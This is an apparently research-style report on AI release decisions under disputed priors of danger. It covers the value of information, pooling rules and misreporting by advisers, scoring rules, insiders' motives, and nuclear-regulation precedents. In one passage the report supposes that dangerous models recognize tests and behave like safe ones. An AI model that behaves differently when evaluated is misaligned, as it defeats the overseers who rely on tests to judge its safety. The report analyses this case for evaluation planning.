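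Recent work on AI evaluation applies the same principle. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show that for a company evaluating an AI agent already in use, a finding has no value exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) describes a "shadow run", in which an AI system works alongside the existing process without affecting it. The run reveals the system's errors but not its business value, so the paper sets the run's EVSI for business value at zero. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they build it.

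### The running example

Suppose the evaluator will run the usual test once and gives equal weight to priors of 0.38% and 50%. The average prior is 25.2%, the best cut-off for it is −0.41, and the expected loss is 0.594. If the evaluator could first learn which prior was right, the expected loss would be 0.116 half the time and 0.454 the other half, or 0.285 on average. Learning the prior thus reduces the expected loss by 0.309.

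The table compares this with what the evaluator could save by learning more about the system, and repeats the calculation for priors of 0.38% and 3%.

| What the evaluator learns | Saving, priors 0.38% and 50% | Saving, priors 0.38% and 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Which prior is right | 0.309 | 0.042 |
| Result of a second independent test | 0.240 | 0.146 |
| Results of two more independent tests | 0.391 | 0.213 |
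| Whether the system is dangerous | 0.594 | 0.289 |

If the disputed priors are 0.38% and 50%, learning which is right is worth more than a second test but less than two more tests. If they are 0.38% and 3%, a second test is worth about 3.5 times as much as learning the prior. This is because the best cut-off is 1.83 for a prior of 0.38%, 0.78 for 3% and −0.96 for 50%. A compromise cut-off does little harm when the priors are 0.38% and 3%, but when they are 0.38% and 50%, any compromise is far from the best cut-off for at least one of them.

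The savings in the table can't be added together. With the wider pair, once the evaluator has run a second test, learning the prior saves only 0.168 more, because the decision depends less on the prior when the evidence about the system is stronger.

Tests cost little compared with these savings if the decision is important. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that single tasks in some benchmarks for AI agents use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. A test of a thousand tasks at $300 each would cost $300,000. If withholding a safe model costs $10 million, a second test is worth $2.4 million with the wider pair of priors and about $1.5 million with the narrower one.

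All this assumes that the second test is informative. If dangerous models recognize tests and behave like safe ones, neither test is worth anything. Learning whether the prior is 0.38% or 50% is then worth 0.403, more than it was when the second test worked. So the case for studying the prior is strongest when evaluators can't trust their tests. But a base-rate study that relies on the same tests would fail too.

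### What learning the prior means in practice

Learning which prior is right would provide partial perfect information, which means knowing one input exactly while the others remain uncertain. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes the expected value of this information as the maximum benefit from further research on that input. A real study of the prior will usually provide less benefit.

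Suppose a base-rate study could determine without error whether each of 30 comparable systems was dangerous. If the candidate priors are 0.38% and 50%, the study would almost certainly show which was right, because it would probably find no dangerous systems under the first and about 15 under the second. It would therefore be worth nearly the full 0.309. If the candidates are 0.38% and 3%, the study would find no dangerous systems 89% of the time under the first and 40% of the time under the second. It would then save only 0.009 per decision, about a fifth of what learning the prior exactly would save. Reliably separating these two priors would take about 300 systems.

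A forecasting tournament is another way to study the prior, but it helps only if it shows whom to believe. The 2022 tournament did not, because forecasters' accuracy on its resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. In *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that documenting how experts underestimate AI progress is less useful than identifying which experts to trust. The institute is now trying to identify them.

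Researchers can also try to resolve a question on which forecasters differ. In a study with eight superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found that questions developed from interviews with experts were, on average, nine times as informative about extinction from AI as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But an informative question can still be useless for a decision. Suppose the answer would move someone from a prior of 20% to either 28% or 15.7%. At a cost ratio of 50, that person should withhold an untested model in both cases, so the answer has no value for that decision.

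### One estimate, many decisions

Studying the prior has the advantage that one estimate can inform many decisions, while a test of one system mostly informs the decision about that system. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies this effect formally by combining a decision with a separate one that depends on the same unknown. When the decisions are alike, the value of the information is multiplied by the number of decisions. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* puts the value of perfect information about programs for juvenile delinquents at €46,000 per adolescent, or €176 million for the 3,820 who are eligible.

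Suppose a study that settles the prior costs 2 in the running example's units, and a second test costs 0.1 per system. If the disputed priors are 0.38% and 50%, the study recovers its cost after seven decisions, and after twelve it is better than giving every system a second test. If they are 0.38% and 3%, the study takes 48 decisions to recover its cost and is never better than the second test, because the test's net saving per system (0.046) is larger than the study's gross saving per system (0.042). Reusing the study's estimate therefore helps a lot when the dispute is wide, but may not be enough to justify the study over a second test when it is narrow.

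Learning the prior can also reduce how much testing each system needs. In Kaur's example with even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, the evaluator needs 9,204 prompts without a harmful answer if the riskier model misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts. If a study showed that the right prior was 3%, 2,257 prompts would be enough, and at 0.38%, release would make sense without any test prompts.

How long an estimate stays useful also matters. A base rate measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next, and test results can go out of date too. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, and estimated that after about five weeks the uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen between versions. They call this figure imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes, but it suggests that an evaluator may have to keep repeating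 the same test on a system that keeps changing.

People disagree about how valuable forecasting research has been. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* says that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and should have seen tangible results by now. In reply, the institute's chief executive says that much of its influence on AI companies and governments is confidential, and compares its work to a public good with widely spread benefits. In one public example, the 2022 tournament partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving to request proposals for better AI benchmarks. *improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even modest gains in information would save a massive number of lives in expectation. That is plausible if the forecasts affect large decisions, but high stakes don't make a forecast valuable if everyone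 would act the same way without it.

### The weights are also a prior

The calculations so far gave each candidate prior a weight of one half. These weights are a prior over priors, and a committee that can't agree on a prior may not agree on the weights either. The next table shows how the weights affect the ranking for priors of 0.38% and 50%.

| Weight on 50% | Saving from learning the prior | Saving from a second test |
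|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Someone nearly sure which prior is right should prefer the second test, while someone in real doubt should prefer to study the prior. Learning the prior can save at most 0.38, which is also the largest regret under the minimax-regret rule for this credal set. The two figures match because the weights that make learning the prior most valuable give an average prior of 12.6%, which is the prior the minimax-regret rule acts on. The committee can therefore reject any study of the prior that costs more than 0.38 per decision without agreeing on the weights.

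*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) distinguishes two ways to value information when there is only a credal set. One is to calculate the usual value under every prior in the set and report the range. For a second test in the running example, with a credal set from 0.38% to 50%, the range is 0.05 to 0.26. The test is worth running under every prior if it costs less than 0.05, and under none if it costs more than 0.26. The highest value occurs at a prior of about 13%, so checking only the ends of the credal set, where the values are 0.05 and 0.15, would miss it.

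Iskandar's main example is a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. In a standard analysis with one set of assumptions, perfect information is worth £329 per patient, which would justify research costing £250 per patient. Across the whole credal set, the value ranges from £84 to £514, so whether the research is worthwhile depends on the assumptions.

The other way is to choose a decision rule for the credal set and measure how much the information improves that rule's result. For minimax regret, we can measure regret against the lowest expected cost attainable with the first test alone. For priors from 0.38% to 50%, a second test cuts the largest regret from 0.38 to 0.12, while learning the prior cuts it to zero. For priors from 0.38% to 3%, learning the prior lowers the largest regret by only 0.04, while a second test lowers it by 0.10. Both rankings match those from equal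 weights, but this method doesn't require choosing weights.

### Valuing more data without any prior

*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) uses minimax regret to value a follow-up study when researchers have no prior. Its "A-value" is the break-even cost of the follow-up. Researchers should collect more data if the study costs less than this, and otherwise decide now. Calculating the A-value requires only an estimate of the policy's effect and the standard errors of that estimate and of the planned follow-up. The paper applies the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programs, assuming a $10 million rollout. The median break-even cost was about $3,500 but the mean was $310,000, so more research would be very valuable for a few programs and nearly worthless for most. Only three programs justified a follow-up costing $500,000.

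Their method would need changes for a release decision. It leaves out the benefits people lose while waiting for the follow-up. That is reasonable for a policy that will last many years, but less so for an AI model that a company may replace within months. It also allows for effects of any size up to some limit, so it can't use the information in a credal set.

In *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice*, Manski and Tetenov address a similar problem in medicine, where doctors rarely agree on a prior. They propose collecting enough data to keep regret below a chosen limit whatever the truth is. In the running example, one test can guarantee an expected cost of at most 0.60 whatever the prior, two tests can guarantee at most 0.35, and five at most 0.07. An evaluator who can run five independent tests would therefore lose little by leaving the dispute over the prior unsettled.

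### When free information does harm

Free information can't have negative value for an evaluator who can ignore it. Iskandar shows that it can have negative value for an evaluator who guards against the worst prior in a credal set and has to act on the information. In the earlier example of a signal that might mean either danger or safety, a rule that forced the committee to release models with one signal and withhold those with the other could make the committee worse off by 4.41.

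Philosophers disagree about what this implies for credal sets, since it seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022), Bradley and Steele favor decision theories that permit people with imprecise beliefs to avoid such evidence but never require them to avoid it.

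## Do thresholds tempt people to misstate their priors?

An evaluator who builds an average or a credal set from other people's priors relies on them to report what they believe. But if a company or government will act once the pooled figure passes a threshold, anyone who cares whether it acts has a reason to misstate their prior.

### What one adviser can do to a panel

Suppose five advisers believe the chance that a model is dangerous is 0.25%, 0.38%, 1%, 3% and 12%. These are the five tournament figures averaged earlier, used here as system-level priors. The company will pool the advisers' reports and use the result to set the cut-off for the test in the running example, with a cost ratio of 50. The table compares the results when all five report honestly and when one doesn't.

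| Pooling rule | Everyone honest | 12% adviser reports 50% | 0.25% adviser reports one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.3% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Interval between the extremes | 0.25%–12% | 0.25%–50% | Almost 0–12% |
| Prior implied by minimax regret over that interval | 3.9% | 12.2% | 3.4% |
| Prior implied by Gamma-minimax over that interval | 12% | 20% | 12% |

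The most worried adviser wants the company to use a prior of 12%. If the company uses the mean of the reported priors, this adviser can get that result by reporting about 55%. Even if the other four all responded by reporting zero, the mean would still be 11%. The most skeptical adviser can barely lower the mean, because the most they can do is report zero instead of 0.25%.

Minimax regret is especially vulnerable to misreporting because it depends only on the end points, and each end point is one person's report. By reporting 50%, the worried adviser raises the implied prior from 3.9% to 12.2%, almost exactly the figure they believe. The skeptic can lower it only to 3.4%. But the skeptic has much more influence if the company withholds a model only when every prior in the interval favors withholding. By reporting one in a billion, the skeptic raises the top of the threshold interval from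 8 to 20,000,000, and no realistic test result would be strong enough evidence of danger to reach that.

The median doesn't move in either case. The worried adviser is already above it, so a higher report changes nothing. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a general version of this. If a rule treats everyone alike, never picks a result that everyone would want to change, and never rewards a false report, it must be a median of the reports and some fixed extra ballots, with fewer extra ballots than people. A company that wants to be more cautious than its median adviser could add two fixed ballots at 100%. The median of the seven ballots would be 3%, and nobody could gain by exaggerating.

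Gamma-minimax is one of Moulin's rules. In the running example, it uses the highest report as the prior if all are below 20%, the lowest if all are above 20%, and 20% otherwise. This is the median of the five reports and four fixed ballots at 20%. The worried adviser who reports 50% therefore ends up with a prior of 20%, which is higher than they wanted. They would have done better to report honestly.

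*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) states the precise conditions these results need. The options must lie along a line, and each person must have one favorite and like the others less the further they are from it on either side. That holds here because each adviser has a single best cut-off. The company also needs a rule for ties when the number of advisers is even. If the 0.25% adviser leaves and the company averages the two middle reports, the result is 2%, and the 3% adviser can raise it to 3% by reporting 5%.

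Even when the conditions hold, the median protects the choice of cut-off but doesn't reveal what people believe. Suppose the adviser at 1% thinks the cost ratio should be 500 instead of 50. They want the cut-off the company would use for a prior of 9.2%, so they report 9.2%, and the median rises to 3%. The company should therefore ask about costs separately or accept that it is collecting votes on a cut-off. The median also doesn't protect against someone who chooses the panel, since adding two worried members would have the same effect as the two permanent ballots.

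### Why listeners discount warnings

Most experts who give a probability of AI catastrophe state it in public rather than on a panel with a rule for pooling estimates, and officials decide how to interpret it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty and the listener can't check it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows more than the listener but wants a somewhat different action. It shows that the speaker can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives formulas for a simple case, which we can apply to AI. In our example, a researcher knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. An official wants restrictions to match the danger, and the researcher wants them 0.1 higher.

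If the official took reports literally, the researcher would add 0.1 to each one. The official would expect this and subtract it, and the researcher would then add more. The researcher can therefore credibly report only whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and the official responds with restrictions of 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. A researcher who knows that the danger is 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.4, halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the researcher wants restrictions only 0.02 higher than the official does, the researcher can credibly report which of five ranges the danger falls in. If the difference is 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing from the reports.

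The official also learns nothing from someone who wants the same decision whatever the level of danger, such as a campaigner who would always support a pause or a lobbyist who would always oppose one.

Hubinger and Nanda both gave a range ("more than 10%" and "10% or more") instead of a precise figure. The theory predicts this from speakers with an interest in the outcome, but honest people also give ranges when they are very uncertain. The theory assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them, and most people don't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying freely and being completely unable to lie as two extremes, and real communication can fall anywhere between them. A listener who discounts everyone's claims as heavily as the theory implies will ignore some honest warnings.

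### Paying people to be honest

Forecasting tournaments try to make honesty pay by using a proper scoring rule, under which people expect the best score if they report what they believe. The Brier rule, for example, charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes q and reports r, the expected penalty is

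q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The last term is zero only if r equals q, but it grows slowly at first, so a small lie adds little to the expected penalty. If the largest possible penalty is $100, someone who believes 12% and reports 22% raises their expected penalty by $1. A person who cares strongly about a release decision would accept that to influence it.

The rule fails completely for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty. The first term on the left disappears, leaving (1 − q)r², which is smallest when r is zero. Someone who believes extinction is 50% likely would therefore do best by reporting 0%.

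One substitute is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict the median forecast of another group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery. The median error scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, where lower is better, so rewarding people for matching the superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring did slightly less well on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates.

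That is encouraging, but the participants had no stake in what anyone did with their forecasts, and everyone would soon see the answers to the questions. Karger and colleagues admit that the method isn't "knave-proof". If three forecasters expect each other to answer zero without doing any research, each maximizes their prize by doing the same. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks the other group is biased has an incentive to copy the bias. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong track records, at least some of whom the others know to be conscientious.

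The paper on reciprocal scoring also discusses forecasters who know something the other group doesn't, and who would score better by leaving it out of their forecasts. With large teams this should rarely matter. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding out what an employee has seen of an unreleased model, so reciprocal scoring would reward the employee for ignoring some of the most relevant evidence.

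The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. They may be better forecasters. But skeptics may also find it easier to predict the views of a mostly skeptical crowd, and the tournament's results can't rule that out.

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people for how well their reports fit other people's. In most of these methods, people do best by reporting honestly only if others do too. *Surrogate Scoring Rules (2018)* tries to remove this condition by scoring forecasts against an imperfect stand-in for the truth and correcting for the stand-in's error rates, much as the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a base rate. *Replication Markets (2020)* tries the technique on forecasts about scientific claims that might never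 be retested, and describes finding a stand-in with known error rates as the remaining challenge.

For extinction, that challenge looks insurmountable, because nobody can measure how often a stand-in wrongly indicates extinction. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction (2019)* describes a method that uses an adjusted average of the forecasts as the stand-in, which works only if that average is unbiased. If half the panel is exaggerating, the organizers will judge everyone against a standard that includes the exaggeration.

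Organizers can also pay for accuracy on short-term questions related to the long-term one. This rewards honesty only about the short-term questions. Accuracy on those that had resolved by 2025 was almost unrelated to people's estimates of extinction risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions that resolve by 2030 should show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on that risk. Short-term questions are probably more useful as a check on consistency. If someone says in public that extinction within ten years is 50% likely, but under a scoring rule gives only a 2% chance of any serious loss of control in the next three years, they should be able to explain why.

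### Do people exaggerate the danger, or play it down?

The dispute over motives became much louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger gave his estimate in a post supporting Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's planned public offering. Critics also suspected that the leading companies wanted regulation that would hurt smaller rivals.

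Rivals had already made the same accusation. Axios reported that in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over its restricted release of Mythos. But days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders warned that AI was entering a frightening and hard-to-control phase.

Coxon made the opposite accusation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

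Coxon's resignation cost him money, which is good evidence that he means what he says. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (Axios, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity*, 2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI. His sacrifice can't show that he is right about the danger or about what his colleagues privately think.

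The effect on the share sale is also hard to explain if the warning was marketing. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded by calling for the sale to be paused until someone had investigated the claims. A company could have found a less risky way to impress investors. The people who dismissed the warning had interests too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop" while his department was fighting Anthropic in court.

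Some of the harshest critics don't think the researchers are lying. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that the companies could stop developing their most dangerous kinds of agents with almost no loss of projected revenue, and guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert considers Coxon sincere but thinks that life inside the labs distorts people's judgment. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects even to honestly stated numbers, because the public will assume that an expert's 10% rests on data.

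The size of the reaction is weak evidence of who is right. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar one on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. But it can make agreement look wider than it is, so an evaluator shouldn't count people who joined in afterward as independent sources.

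### How to tell a lie from a biased sample

If people exaggerate for money, their private estimates should be lower than their public ones, and their public ones should change when their interests do. The little evidence available suggests that they don't exaggerate for money. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and his estimate was still 10% to 20% in August 2026. Internal messages released in a lawsuit would be a much better test.

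Social pressure can push estimates in either direction. Researchers could measure it by asking employees for a probability and randomly assigning them to answer anonymously or under their own names. If the anonymous answers are lower, people inside the companies feel pressure to sound worried. If they are higher, Coxon is right that people tone down their fears.

Selection would pass both of these tests, because everyone involved could be sincere. Anthropic asks job candidates about putting its mission ahead of its future share price, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). People who already fear AI may also be more likely to apply to a company known for safety. In the extreme case where a company hires only people who start with an estimate of 10% or more, and none of them changes their mind, an outsider would hear "more than 10%" from its staff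 whether or not AI was dangerous. Their statements would have a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as a paid lobbyist's. Measuring selection would require recording people's estimates before they join and again after they have worked with unreleased models.

Sincere bias is the hardest to detect, since it would still be present in anonymous estimates and even in those of people who resign at a personal loss. Scored short-term forecasts should reveal it if worried insiders keep predicting a larger number of serious incidents than occur. Lambert concedes that these insiders have repeatedly been right about AI's capabilities, but thinks they overestimate how much AI will speed up its own development.

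Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. They may be more worried because they have seen more evidence. They may also have joined when the company attracted more committed recruits, and its chief executive has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Comparing new and long-serving staff with the same access to unreleased models would help separate these explanations. If the new staff become just as worried after seeing the models, outsiders should take the seniority pattern much more seriously.

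## How does nuclear safety act on accident frequencies that experts dispute?

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem for fifty years. They set safety requirements for accidents so rare that nobody has seen one, using estimates from experts who can disagree by a factor of a hundred and who sometimes work for the industry. They license reactors mostly without resolving these disagreements.

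### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

The main tool for estimating accident frequencies in nuclear safety is probabilistic risk assessment. The analyst lists the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimates how often each happens per year. The analyst then draws an event tree of what could follow each one, with a branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. Each path through the tree is a sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along the path. The core damage frequency is the total for all sequences that damage the reactor's fuel.

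Suppose a plant has a small pipe break once in 1,000 years, and either of two pumps can supply enough cooling water. Each pump fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in one break out of 10,000, so such breaks damage the core once in 10 million years. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as the same maintenance mistake, core damage is about 11 times more frequent.

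According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, was the first full-scope use of these techniques. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that its error bounds were "greatly understated" because of poor data, faulty statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause. However, WASH-1400 gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made its estimates too pessimistic.

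Understating the uncertainty can change a decision even if the central estimate is right. Suppose the median core damage frequency is 1 in 20,000 per year and the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If the 95th percentile is 5 times the median, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. If it is 30 times the median, the mean is about 1 in 2,400, because the high values add much more to the mean than the low values subtract.

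The NRC accepted the criticism and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Some thought the study had been too optimistic, but Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

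Lewis and colleagues nevertheless wanted the NRC to use the method more. They thought WASH-1400 was good at showing which accidents mattered most, and complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect that study's findings about small leaks and human error. Six months later, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island let coolant escape, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts are much rarer than the upper limit implied by operating experience.

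### The earthquake dispute

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the NRC, covering 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund, did the other. Livermore questioned experts individually, while EPRI put its earthquake experts into teams and had its own analysts choose and weight the models of how shaking spreads.

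The two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians were much closer. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) report that nobody had fully explained the difference, despite several attempts. They wrote as the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI had set up to prevent such disputes, and concluded that how a study collects and combines opinions often matters more than the geology.

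They warn that a single expert can determine the mean. Suppose four experts think damaging shaking happens at a site once in 100,000 years, and a fifth thinks it happens once in 1,000 years. With equal weights, the mean frequency is about once in 4,800 years, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. The median is still once in 100,000 years.

Budnitz and colleagues want the panel to represent the whole informed scientific community. Their solution is therefore to give an opinion held by one expert in a hundred a weight of 1/100, even if that expert is one of five panelists. In the example, this lowers the mean to about once in 50,000 years. They had in mind a real expert who gave a probability of 100% to earthquakes of the highest intensity throughout the Northwest.

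The SSHAC process is meant to make such corrections unnecessary. It has four levels of effort, and at the highest, a facilitator leads a panel through two stages. Each expert first evaluates all the competing models, including those they dislike, and then estimates how the wider community's opinions are distributed. Experts may argue for their own model only when the facilitator asks them to explain it. They practice "active listening" by explaining a colleague's reasoning back to that colleague, and they see what their answers imply before finalizing them. Independent reviewers follow the process from the start. The panel has to agree on the range of views a well-informed community would hold, but its members can still disagree about earthquakes.

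Giving a lone dissenter among 100 experts a weight of 1% is a sensible way to stop one stubborn person from controlling the result, but the weight reflects how representative the opinion is, not whether it is correct. If the dissenter has noticed something the other 99 missed, the estimate will be too low. Budnitz and colleagues partly guard against this by calling an expert with an unusual view an outlier only if the expert also lacks solid data or reasoning for it. They advise giving such an expert every opportunity to defend the view.

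The SSHAC process is now part of nuclear regulation. US rules require applicants to address the uncertainty in earthquake estimates, and the NRC published guidance on the process in response.

### How often do large pipes break?

US reactors must have emergency cooling that can handle the sudden, complete break of their largest coolant pipe. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found no documented break of this kind in more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation, at 647 reactors in 35 countries. By the rule of three, this record shows with 95% confidence only that such breaks happen less than once in about 6,700 reactor-years. The record is too short to distinguish a rate of once in 10,000 reactor-years from one of once in 10 million.

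The NRC therefore asked a panel of twelve specialists to estimate the accident frequencies. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829) describes the procedure. A few panelists first calculated break frequencies for well-defined reference cases, using operating records and models of how cracks grow. In day-long individual interviews, each panelist then estimated how often other pipes and components would fail relative to the reference cases, and gave upper and lower bounds. NRC staff combined each panelist's answers into a total frequency and widened the ranges of panelists who seemed overconfident compared with the rest of the group.

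Panelists mostly agreed about what makes pipes break, but not about how often they break. The table shows how much the result depends on how their mean estimates are pooled. Boiling-water reactors make steam inside the reactor vessel, and pressurized-water reactors make it in a separate circuit.

| Reactor type and minimum break size | Geometric mean, breaks per million plant-years | Arithmetic mean, breaks per million plant-years | Ratio |
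|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water, 7 inches | 7.3 | 260 | 36 |
| Boiling water, 18 inches | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Boiling water, 41 inches | 0.0063 | 0.056 | 9 |
| Pressurized water, 7 inches | 1.6 | 9.4 | 6 |
| Pressurized water, 14 inches | 0.20 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Pressurized water, 31 inches | 0.029 | 1.5 | 52 |

Most of the difference in the first row comes from one panelist, who expected corrosion cracks in the large recirculation pipes to lead directly to a large break and gave a frequency about 100 times higher than the others did. For the largest breaks in pressurized-water reactors, the same panelist's median was close to everyone else's, but the range around it was so wide that the mean was far higher. An expert can therefore raise an arithmetic mean by being less certain than the others, as well as by expecting more frequent breaks.

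The NRC used the geometric mean for its main estimates because it was close to the panel's median and generally agreed with experience. Operating records show about 550 small breaks per million plant-years at boiling-water reactors, compared with 650 under the geometric mean and 1,400 under the arithmetic mean. This favors the geometric mean only slightly, because the panelists knew the records for small breaks and nobody has records for large ones. As with AI forecasts, the arithmetic mean may still be better for calculating expected harm. The NRC declined to recommend one set of estimates for every purpose.

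The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the estimates for a proposed rule that would set a "transition break size". Plants would still have to show that they could cope with larger breaks, but could use less pessimistic assumptions to do so. The staff started from a frequency of 10 breaks per million reactor-years. For boiling-water reactors, the mean estimated frequency falls below that figure at break sizes between 3 and 7 inches under geometric pooling, and between 7 and 18 inches under arithmetic pooling. For pressurized-water reactors, it does so between 3 and 7 inches under both methods.

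The staff considered all the sensitivity studies and the sizes of actual pipes, and proposed transition sizes of about 20 inches for boiling-water reactors and 14 inches for pressurized-water reactors. At those sizes, the mean frequency is below 10 per million under both methods, so the choice between them no longer affects the decision. The drawback was that plants had to keep the stricter assumptions for some breaks that are probably very rare.

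### How the regulator decides

When a plant's operator wants to make a change that affects safety, the NRC can compare the estimated increase in risk with the limits in its Regulatory Guide 1.174. An increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year counts as very small and is usually acceptable. For an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year, the plant's total core damage frequency should be below 1 in 10,000 per year. The NRC doesn't normally consider larger increases. A second set of limits, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate.

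These limits serve the same purpose as the break-even probability in a release decision. Because the NRC sets them in advance for every plant, the people estimating a frequency don't also have to argue about how much harm an accident would do.

The guide applies the limits to mean values, which makes sense if the aim is to limit expected harm, but this leaves open how to combine the means of twelve experts who disagree. Suppose a change at a boiling-water plant would make breaks of 7 inches or more 10 percentage points more likely to damage the core. Using the geometric mean of the experts' values, core damage frequency rises by 0.73 per million years, which is very small. Using the arithmetic mean, it rises by 26 per million years, which is large enough that the change would normally not be considered. If the change added only 0.3 percentage points, the increase would be very small with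 either mean. A sensitivity study repeats the calculation in this way for each disputed input to find out whether the dispute affects the decision.

The NRC's guide also requires a change to preserve safety margins and defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. These layers make disputed frequencies less important. If emergency cooling failed in one break out of 1,000, 7-inch breaks would damage the core between 0.007 and 0.26 times per million years, depending on the estimate. The two estimates still differ by a factor of 36, but both are very low. This works only if the break doesn't also disable the cooling, which is why common causes of failure matter so much.

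For more frequent events, analysts can start from an industry-wide prior and update it with the plant's own record, as empirical Bayes does with AI models. Small breaks at pressurized-water reactors, including ruptured steam-generator tubes, have happened about 3.6 times per 1,000 plant-years. Suppose the prior is given the same weight as an observation of half an event in 139 plant-years. After 25 years without a break, the estimate for a plant falls to 0.5/(139 + 25), or 3.0 per 1,000 years. If the plant has had one break in those 25 years, the estimate rises to 9.1 per 1,000 years.

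The same method is nearly useless for the largest pipes. With a mean of 0.029 breaks per million years, a prior equivalent to half a break carries as much weight as about 17 million years of operation, so 25 years without a break barely change the estimate. Even a break would only triple it, although most engineers would then conclude that the original figure was badly wrong.

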